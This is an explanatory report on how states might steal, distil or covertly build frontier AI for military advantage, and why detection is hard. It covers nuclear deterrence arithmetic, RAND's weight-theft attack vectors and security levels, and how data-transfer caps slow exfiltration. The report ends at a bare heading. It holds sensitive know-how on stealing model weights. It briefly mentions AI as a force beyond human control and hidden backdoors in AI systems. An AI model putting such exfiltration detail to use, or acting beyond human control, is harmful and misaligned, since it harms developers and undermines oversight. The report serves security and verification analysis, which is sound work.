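# State theft and covert military use of advanced AI: how the scenarios are analysed and why they would be hard to detect

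## What is feared, and the concepts needed to follow it

One fear about artificial intelligence (AI) and war is that a rival state will acquire AI that shifts the military balance, and that nobody else will notice in time to respond. The rival might build the AI in secret or steal it from a foreign laboratory. Most of the public accusations come from the United States and concern China. Chinese officials and military researchers have similar fears about the United States, and the Chinese government rejects many of the US allegations. Judging these fears and accusations requires some knowledge of how developers make and run AI, and of a few older ideas from intelligence work.

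### How a frontier model is made and run

An AI model is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A general-purpose model can write, program, interpret images and solve scientific problems, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such a model as a network of simple processing units in layers, where each connection between two units has a numerical strength. During training, the network processes huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts these numbers slightly each time the network makes a mistake. The final numbers are called the model weights.

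Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the expense is in the first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, with less computing and more human labour.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. A single answer takes very little processing compared with training, but a state that wants thousands of copies working around the clock still needs a great many chips. It needs even more for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. "Compute" means the chips and the processing work for both training and inference.

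Training a model is slow and expensive, but it produces a file, the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the data, engineers or months of work needed to train it, which makes weights a target for theft. A state could also steal research secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how behind a model, which would help it train the next one.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model without the developer seeing, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall it and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily. Other developers keep the weights and sell access, so customers send questions to the company's computers and receive answers. Those answers can still be used to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model (the "student")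 on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Researchers have refined capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot by itself push beyond the frontier. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, adds that distillation can neither reproduce a leading model's full capabilities nor remove the need for advanced chips.

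### The chain from acquisition to use

Scenarios of sudden advantage differ a good deal in their details, but they share five steps:

1. Obtain the capability, meaning a model (or the means to train one) that can do something of military value.
2. Run it at scale, with enough chips and electricity for many copies or for long, hard problems.
3. Adapt it to military use by adding the armed forces' own data, connecting it to their systems and training people to work with it.
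4. Use it, whether in battle, in espionage and sabotage, or as a threat.
5. Stay unnoticed until then, which is a condition on all the other steps and not something that happens after them.

Public discussion tends to focus on the first step. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, gives more weight to the second step. It proposes that governments track "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality, and "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. A country with many scattered chips could do worse on the second measure in a crisis than one with fewer chips under tighter organisation.

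The third step can be slow. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the same researchers that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well those forces absorb it. The attempt is unusually visible in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and that touch on AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants, but don't prove that it has working systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications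 and finds that many in the PLA expect major obstacles, including scarce real-world data and commanders who know too little about AI.

The scenario fails if any one step fails, and each step also gives someone a chance to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that outside observers have a one-in-five chance of spotting each of the first four steps, and that these chances are independent. The state's chance of completing all four unseen is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a state that hides one step well will probably hide the others well too, and this raises the figure.

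### Three ways to obtain the capability

A state can develop AI openly, through companies that train, advertise and sell models which the armed forces later adopt. Because AI is dual use, meaning it suits both civilian and military purposes, the state has only the military purpose to hide. Much American concern about China is about this kind of development. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines models that Chinese companies offer worldwide. According to the Chinese version, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), CNAS places these models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It also reports that CNAS considers them already able to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy demands and response delays have so far held back wide deployment.

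A state can also build advanced AI covertly, hiding the project's existence, its scale or its military purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to police limits on AI research, lists among its main threats a government that is highly competent at security and may have secret data centres, and compares this to the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. Inspectors can ask to visit a laboratory they know about, but the main difficulty with a covert programme may be finding out that it exists.

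The remaining way is to take the capability from others. A state may steal weights or research secrets by hacking or through insiders. It may also distil a foreign model, which means training its own model on the foreign model's answers, or download open weights, which is lawful. The most prominent accusations currently concern distillation. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, alleged "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models by China. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The Reuters review in The Straits Times documents that Chinese firms and universities train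 on American models' outputs. It is disputed whether this amounts to theft, since distillation is common elsewhere and not illegal. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, while saying that they were open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property.

The size of the possible advantage depends on whether a state steals a model or develops one covertly. A thief who copies a model can at best match what the victim had on the day of the theft. To get ahead, the thief has to add something, such as further research or faster military adoption. A covert programme could in principle produce a lead, but the state has to fund the development itself.

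### Signs, warnings and mistakes

An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely if a suspected activity is taking place than if it is not. Newspapers piling up on a doorstep indicate that the family is away, but do not prove it, since someone may be ill in bed. The strength of an indicator depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. A new data centre is a weak indicator of a military project, because so many are built to meet civilian demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a stronger example, in which a major AI company claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

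A warning is a judgement that a threat is probably real, given to decision-makers in time for them to act. For example, a neighbour gives a warning by phoning a family abroad to say that a pipe in their home has probably burst, while a plumber can still save the floor. A judgement that arrives after the event does not count, even if it is correct.

Warnings can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist. A missed warning occurs when the threat is real but nobody raises the alarm in time, or nobody listens. With the same evidence, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Both errors can have serious consequences between armed states. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans wrongly believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and this belief contributed to an arms build-up.

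Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack or theft, and on whose behalf. States contest these findings, and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations, although Western researchers in government and private firms have attributed such operations to it.

### Who voices the fear

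The spy chief in Martin's title is Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, who published an article on AI risks in a state journal in September 2026. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either against China. He also warned of large-scale espionage by foreign agencies and attacks on critical infrastructure, and wanted tighter party control of AI so that China could compete militarily with countries like the United States, according to Infobae's Spanish-language New York Times report, *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). At about the same time, a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained that "threat narratives" were making cooperation harder, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls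 them ‘fearmongering’*. Beijing therefore has its own version of the American fear, even though it rejects that fear as an accusation when Americans express it.

Chinese military researchers express similar fears. Wang and colleagues cite a group at the National University of Defense Technology who argue that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country", by which they plainly mean the United States. Others worry about hidden backdoors in AI systems, or about enemy attacks on computing centres and power plants. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier CSET study of 58 Chinese articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts feared American AI could weaken China's ability to retaliate after an attack. They also tended to credit the United States with more military AI than open sources supported, which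 reminded the CSET analysts of the Cold War missile gap. A later CSET study of 59 articles, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that many Chinese experts were concerned that the PLA was behind, at a time when the American security establishment was worried about falling behind China. Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what armed forces privately believe or do, but these make it hard to treat the fear as uniquely American.

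American laboratories voice this concern too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. His company and OpenAI compete with the Chinese developers in question, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. Chinese readers are also wary of American think tanks. The editors who introduce the CNAS translation on Huxiu call it a product of adversarial thinking that serves to lobby for suppressing China.

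### Two claims inside one fear

The fear is that advanced AI can shift the military balance and that a state could acquire it in secret. Either claim can be true without the other. A rival might build a decisive system openly, and other states would then knowingly face a race or a crisis. It might also hide a vast project for years and gain nothing more than better logistics software.

Pruet and colleagues leave both claims open. On power, they contrast a future in which capability rises gently with resources with one in which it jumps, so that a small lead could become decisive. On concealment, they ask whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries possible "in a datacenter with minimal observability", which would erode traditional indicators and set the conditions for strategic surprise. None of the senior security figures they interviewed expressed confidence in predicting the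 outcome.

Some evidence supports the concealment claim. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI, working from public sources, located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. However, Epoch was cataloguing large, visible sites, and an intelligence service also has satellites and informants. It is harder to establish what happens inside a building than to locate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a model its owner uses only internally and in secret is harder to monitor than one offered to the public, and suggests that spies, leaks and whistleblowers could help.

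The two claims are also in tension, because both depend on how much compute a decisive system would need. If it needs far more than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, according to Pruet and colleagues, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If it needs little, the project would be easy to hide, but other states and even small groups could soon build one too, and the advantage might not last.

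Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that measured capability drives the American version of the fear at all. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep asking whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture. No benchmark can settle that question, but a search for a secret programme can help. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search would probably have found one if it existed.

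## Why advanced AI might give a state a decisive military advantage

A state can be much stronger than its rival and still be unable to impose its will. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but Washington can demand only so much because Russia could answer with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes this comparison in a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, argue that AI will not let one nuclear power completely dominate another unless it undermines nuclear deterrence.

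Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. According to Lalwani, an attacker could remove that capability by destroying the victim's whole arsenal, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles launched in retaliation.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) looks beyond nuclear forces to the problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might pose, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee and draws on a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive edge. It might also shift the global balance of power more broadly, help non-experts make dangerous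 weapons, or act as an independent force beyond human control. The fifth problem is that the race to build AGI might cause instability before anyone has it.

### Finding and destroying hidden nuclear forces

Missile silos are in known places, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Submarines and mobile launchers (large trucks that carry missiles along roads) are easy to destroy but hard to find. AI might help an attacker find them.

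Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with the surrounding ocean. However, its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that radar satellites might pick up. None of these traces is reliable alone, but machine learning might be able to combine thousands of weak readings from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and intercepted signals into one estimate of the submarine's position. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. The same radar satellites could search for trucks on land.

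*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a state with a large lead in AI could carry out a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to do six things at once: prevent the defender from launching on warning (firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles), destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics. For example, missile defence is uneconomical if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but the defence would gain the advantage if AI automated most of the engineering and an interceptor cost only $100,000. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make dense satellite constellations and tens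 of thousands of orbiting interceptors affordable.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut in costs look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Some further saving is plausible, because Pimpale points out that production includes a good deal of desk work and that military products carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances.

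### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike is hard because it has to destroy all of the target's weapons. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, an average of five will survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
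|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of facing no surviving launchers therefore needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. Submarines lower the odds further. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying every submarine, the chance of doing both is 72 per cent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

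Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. Suppose that each launcher has one missile with one warhead, and that interceptors stop nine out of ten. The attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each launcher then has a 61 per cent chance that no warhead gets through, compared with 0.6 per cent without interceptors.

All these figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real attack, a single AI system might process the data on all 100 launchers, and a decoy that fools it at one launcher may fool it at the rest. Suppose the system works nine times out of ten, and the attacker then has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. One time in ten, the defender's deceptions succeed and that chance drops to 51 per cent. The overall chance of destroying any given launcher is still 95 per cent, and five still survive on average. But the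 chance that none survives is now 81 per cent, and if the deceptions succeed, about 49 launchers survive.

Correlated failure can thus make complete success much more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but it also limits how confident the attacker can be. In this example, the whole system fails one time in ten, so no improvement in accuracy could raise the chance of complete success much above 90 per cent. The attacker would need to know how likely that shared failure is, and it can't learn this from exercises against its own trucks, because the enemy may have kept its best decoys in reserve.

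### Disabling an opponent's networks

Nuclear forces depend on command, control and communications networks, which carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews. Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch, so an attacker who disabled these networks would not have to find every submarine to prevent retaliation.

AI might do this through hacking. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. A state with such a model might find and exploit enough weaknesses to carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back through cyberspace. Such a strike would not necessarily disable a nuclear arsenal. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, although an attacker might confuse it, delay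 it or make its operators doubt it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that conventional weapons with AI could also attack nuclear command networks physically, which would give even states without nuclear weapons a way to threaten nuclear powers.

Nuclear states were planning for attacks on their networks long before AI. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites research according to which China's command posts are in hardened underground, road-mobile or airborne facilities, and orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from the top military body to the launch units. A state can also automate part of its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument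 that automation makes a first strike less tempting because the strike can't prevent retaliation. But with automated retaliation, a false warning could start a war.

### Massed autonomous weapons

The number of drones that an army can use at once now depends partly on how many people it has to control them. Weapons that navigate, choose targets and coordinate by themselves would remove that limit, and an army could then send more of them than the enemy could shoot down. Mitre lists the contest between precision and mass among the "building blocks" of military competition that AGI could upset. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that such weapons could even knock out command centres and nuclear weapons before the victim can react.

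The evidence so far mostly shows states' ambitions for military AI. The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. The Japan Times' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reports that the state-owned Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco has unveiled a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle as a showcase, so the reported abilities may not reflect what it can do in battle.

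Even a very successful drone army would face the limit that Winter-Levy describes. According to the editors' summary of his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with massive conventional superiority still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Massed autonomous weapons could be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons, or in a war over something that neither side would risk a nuclear exchange for.

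### Faster weapons research and the unforeseen weapon

In the remaining route, AI would speed up science, and one of the results would be a capability no rival had prepared for. This route is the hardest to assess because nobody can say in advance what the weapon would be.

Pruet and colleagues use undersea sensing to illustrate this. They suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would be 50 years ahead of where planners might have expected it to be when the class retires.

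Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, offer a possible physical basis for this. They are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they work only at very low temperatures and so are awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues say that AI has shown promise, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The factor of ten is an assumption, not a forecast, and a new material would still have to be made into a sensor that navies could build in large numbers and spread across an ocean.

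The unforeseen advantage could also come from better planning. In chess, a move can look good for several turns before it turns out to lose the game, so a player who sees far enough ahead can set traps that the opponent can't recognise. Pruet and colleagues suggest that military logistics contain similar traps. If so, a modest increase in the number of steps that an AI system can plan ahead might suddenly open up new options. They report no test of this idea in a military setting.

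It is unclear how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so prolongs their use. Pruet and colleagues, who contrast these two views, think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but concede that very few measurements exist.

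### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese fears that American AI could weaken China's ability to retaliate have become more specific. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from November 2026, for which the correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. Many of the studies are by military researchers, who warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

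The most widely repeated figure comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the investigation, makes clear that this scenario is hypothetical. It concerns how quickly Americans might decide, not whether they could find China's missiles. UDN quotes Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, who says China worries that the United States could attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China has to consider whether, in an extreme case, the United States could combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation.

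None of this shows that American AI can do these things. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) stresses that the investigation does not demonstrate that AI can locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or concealed ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Saalman also urges caution because Chinese academic analyses draw on Western writing and on American systems in particular. A Chinese researcher who repeats an American claim about what AI will do therefore adds no independent support for it.

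Saalman also describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that explains why the fear doesn't depend on a perfect first strike. The report argued that even if AI didn't destroy the basis of deterrence, it could make retaliation less credible, and states might then feel pressure to strike first or rush unsafe AI systems into service. It suggested that defenders could attack the enemy's sensors, feed its AI misleading data or use other deception, but warned that these measures could lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation. More optimistically, it noted that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival they distrust, and that stronger silos could preserve a second strike.

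Some Chinese military researchers worry more about error than about American strength. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. The Chinese and American leaders have an understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI may still shape the information those humans rely on.

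China is meanwhile making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. It has about 620 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, and it has built some 320 silos in its northern deserts. Not all of this is due to AI, because the expansion began well before today's frontier models existed. According to UDN, Xi Jinping started it about ten years ago to make sure that enough missiles would survive a first strike.

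### Why sceptics expect deterrence to hold

Fearon doubts that AGI will ever make a disarming strike reliable, because the task is extremely complex and the attacker could never test the whole operation under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its forces at random, keep computers off outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. He doesn't expect a perfect missile defence either.

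Winter-Levy makes a similar argument about submarines. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and submarines are becoming quieter while commercial shipping makes the ocean noisier. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. To cover the whole area, the attacker would have to put sensors in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

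AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a disagreement over whether AI would undermine deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. Edward Geist thinks that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine", in which case deterrence would hold.

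A state also has to build and launch whatever its AI designs. The first satellite in the radar constellation that Pimpale describes is not due to launch until 2028, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide. A rival that saw the launches would have time to respond, although Pimpale argues that each new silo or submarine could cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leading state to counter.

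Armed forces may then be slow to use the technology they have. Mitre, who takes the possibility of a wonder weapon seriously, points out that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Pruet and colleagues also consider gradual progress, in which no single step would give the leader a decisive advantage. As their example, they cite discussions of AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor.

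Rivals may also catch up. Satellites, interceptors and submarines take years to build, while CNAS estimates that Chinese models are no more than a year behind American ones. If that gap holds, a rival would have AI as capable as the one that designed the leader's weapons long before those weapons were built. The lead might last longer if AI speeds up its own development, or if the best models stay secret.

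Together, these points make a sudden and reliable disarming capability look unlikely in the near future. But most of them depend on the defender having time, as both interviewees acknowledge. Winter-Levy notes that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. He doesn't rule out similar periods in future. Lalwani says that a very rapid increase in AI capability could change this assessment.

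### How a mistaken belief could still cause a war

A government acts on its beliefs about its rival, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Less drastic reactions are also dangerous. According to SIPRI, a nuclear power in this position might adopt launch on warning, which would leave its leaders only minutes to find out whether an alarm is false. Other states could expand their arsenals or try to sabotage the leading state's AI project.

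A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that winning the race to AGI will not let a state rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, other states will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, no matter who is ahead.

The temptation to attack a rival depends on how suddenly AI would give that rival an advantage. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because a war would harm it more than falling further behind. But if a small lead could quickly become decisive, attacking early may seem less bad than waiting. A country is less likely to attack if it believes it still has time to respond. Secrecy can undermine that belief, because a government that can't tell how far its rival has got can't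 tell how much time it has left.

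## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A government that can't tell how advanced its rival's AI is may also fail to notice that the rival has copied a model from one of the government's own laboratories. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so customers can keep using the developer's model as before. The developer has to discover the theft from indirect evidence, such as an odd entry in an access log, a large transfer of data to an unfamiliar address or a tip from an informant. The copy may never appear in public, because the thief can run it in private.

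*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that most intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", the skilled and patient groups that often work for states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

Thieves who steal access to a model are easier to catch than those who copy its weights. Criminals sometimes take over a company's account with an AI provider and resell it, which investigators call "LLMjacking". Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The victim eventually sees these charges on a bill, but someone who has copied the weights runs them on other chips, where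 the victim can't see that they are being used.

### What the thief gains and still lacks

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights and enough chips then needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the large cost of training it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At half a cent, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and today's reasoning models generate far more tokens per answer, but the gap is wide enough to explain the appeal of theft. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards, as users of open-weight models do.

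A state might want a copy of a rival's model even if its own models were just as good. If the rival's armed forces relied on that model, the state could search its copy for inputs that make the model fail. It could try as many times as it needed, with no risk that the owner would notice.

A state that steals a model's weights may be short of chips, and it lacks the engineers who built the model. Its own staff have to get the model working on different hardware, adapt it to military data and find out why it goes wrong.

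The thief also doesn't receive later versions. If CNAS is right about the gap between Chinese and American models, stealing a current American model would save a Chinese developer a year at most. Stealing an unreleased model could save more.

### Who might try, and what would stop them

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways to advance towards a model's weights. It sorted them into nine categories:

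| Category | Number of vectors | What the defender has to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software with known or undiscovered flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Passwords, login tokens and the people who hold them |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The system that decides who may open what |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Spare copies, faulty settings and less secure entrances |
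| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software and the model's own answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Cables, isolated networks and signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Buildings, devices and hardware |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers, equipment and borrowed code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Staff, job applicants and approved visitors |

Only the first four categories, which contain 15 of the 38 vectors, fall under conventional digital security. A company with excellent software defences could therefore still be open to the other 23. The AI-specific category includes distillation.

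RAND also defines five classes of attacker by the resources they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which is the protection that a developer needs to stop it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
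| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scores are least certain for the attackers who matter most in this scenario. But they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

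Each score covers a single operation, but a determined state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. States can also reuse their tools. RAND warns that an estimate such as "$500,000 to break into this browser" may greatly overstate what one more operation costs an intelligence agency that has already paid for the work. This applies to the United States as much as to its rivals. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The framework mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, and a developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government.

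At SL5, a developer would train and study its models on completely isolated networks, with physical limits on how much data could leave. To serve customers, it would need hardware that returns the model's answers but never releases the weights, much as banks use sealed modules that apply cryptographic keys without revealing them. In 2024, RAND thought developers would need years of further work and help from national security agencies to reach this level.

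The laboratories' own public commitments have been more modest. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it aimed them at criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company, so the planned protection roughly matches RAND's SL3. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 to SL4 for future models, with the highest level for those that could automate AI research, but it doesn't state what the company has achieved. Both documents predate the 2026 models, and outsiders can't easily check either company's defences because a detailed account would also help an attacker.

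### Making the file slow to leave

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so defenders can slow their theft by capping outbound traffic. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to leave a network at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, which gives the defender time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this type.

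The cap on outgoing data has to be high enough to allow customer traffic. A service that sent its customers a million tokens a second in total, at about four bytes each, would send 32 megabits a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in just under three days. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping customer traffic separate from the machines that store the weights and allowing only text through the customer channel. However, researchers also need to move models between machines, and every exception makes the cap less useful.

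The 93-day estimate also depends on the file staying the same size. Engineers routinely store weights with fewer digits to save space, though this lowers quality somewhat. A quarter-size copy would take 23 days. The cap also has to cover every route out of the network, and it cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing a less secure copy held by a supplier.

Slowing a theft helps only if the developer detects it before the transfer finishes. Ninety-three days is a long time for a file transfer, but many state intrusions go unnoticed for years. The developer needs an alarm that responds to a small, steady flow of data, and staff who investigate each alarm even though backups or faulty software will cause most of them.

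### Secrets that fit in a conversation

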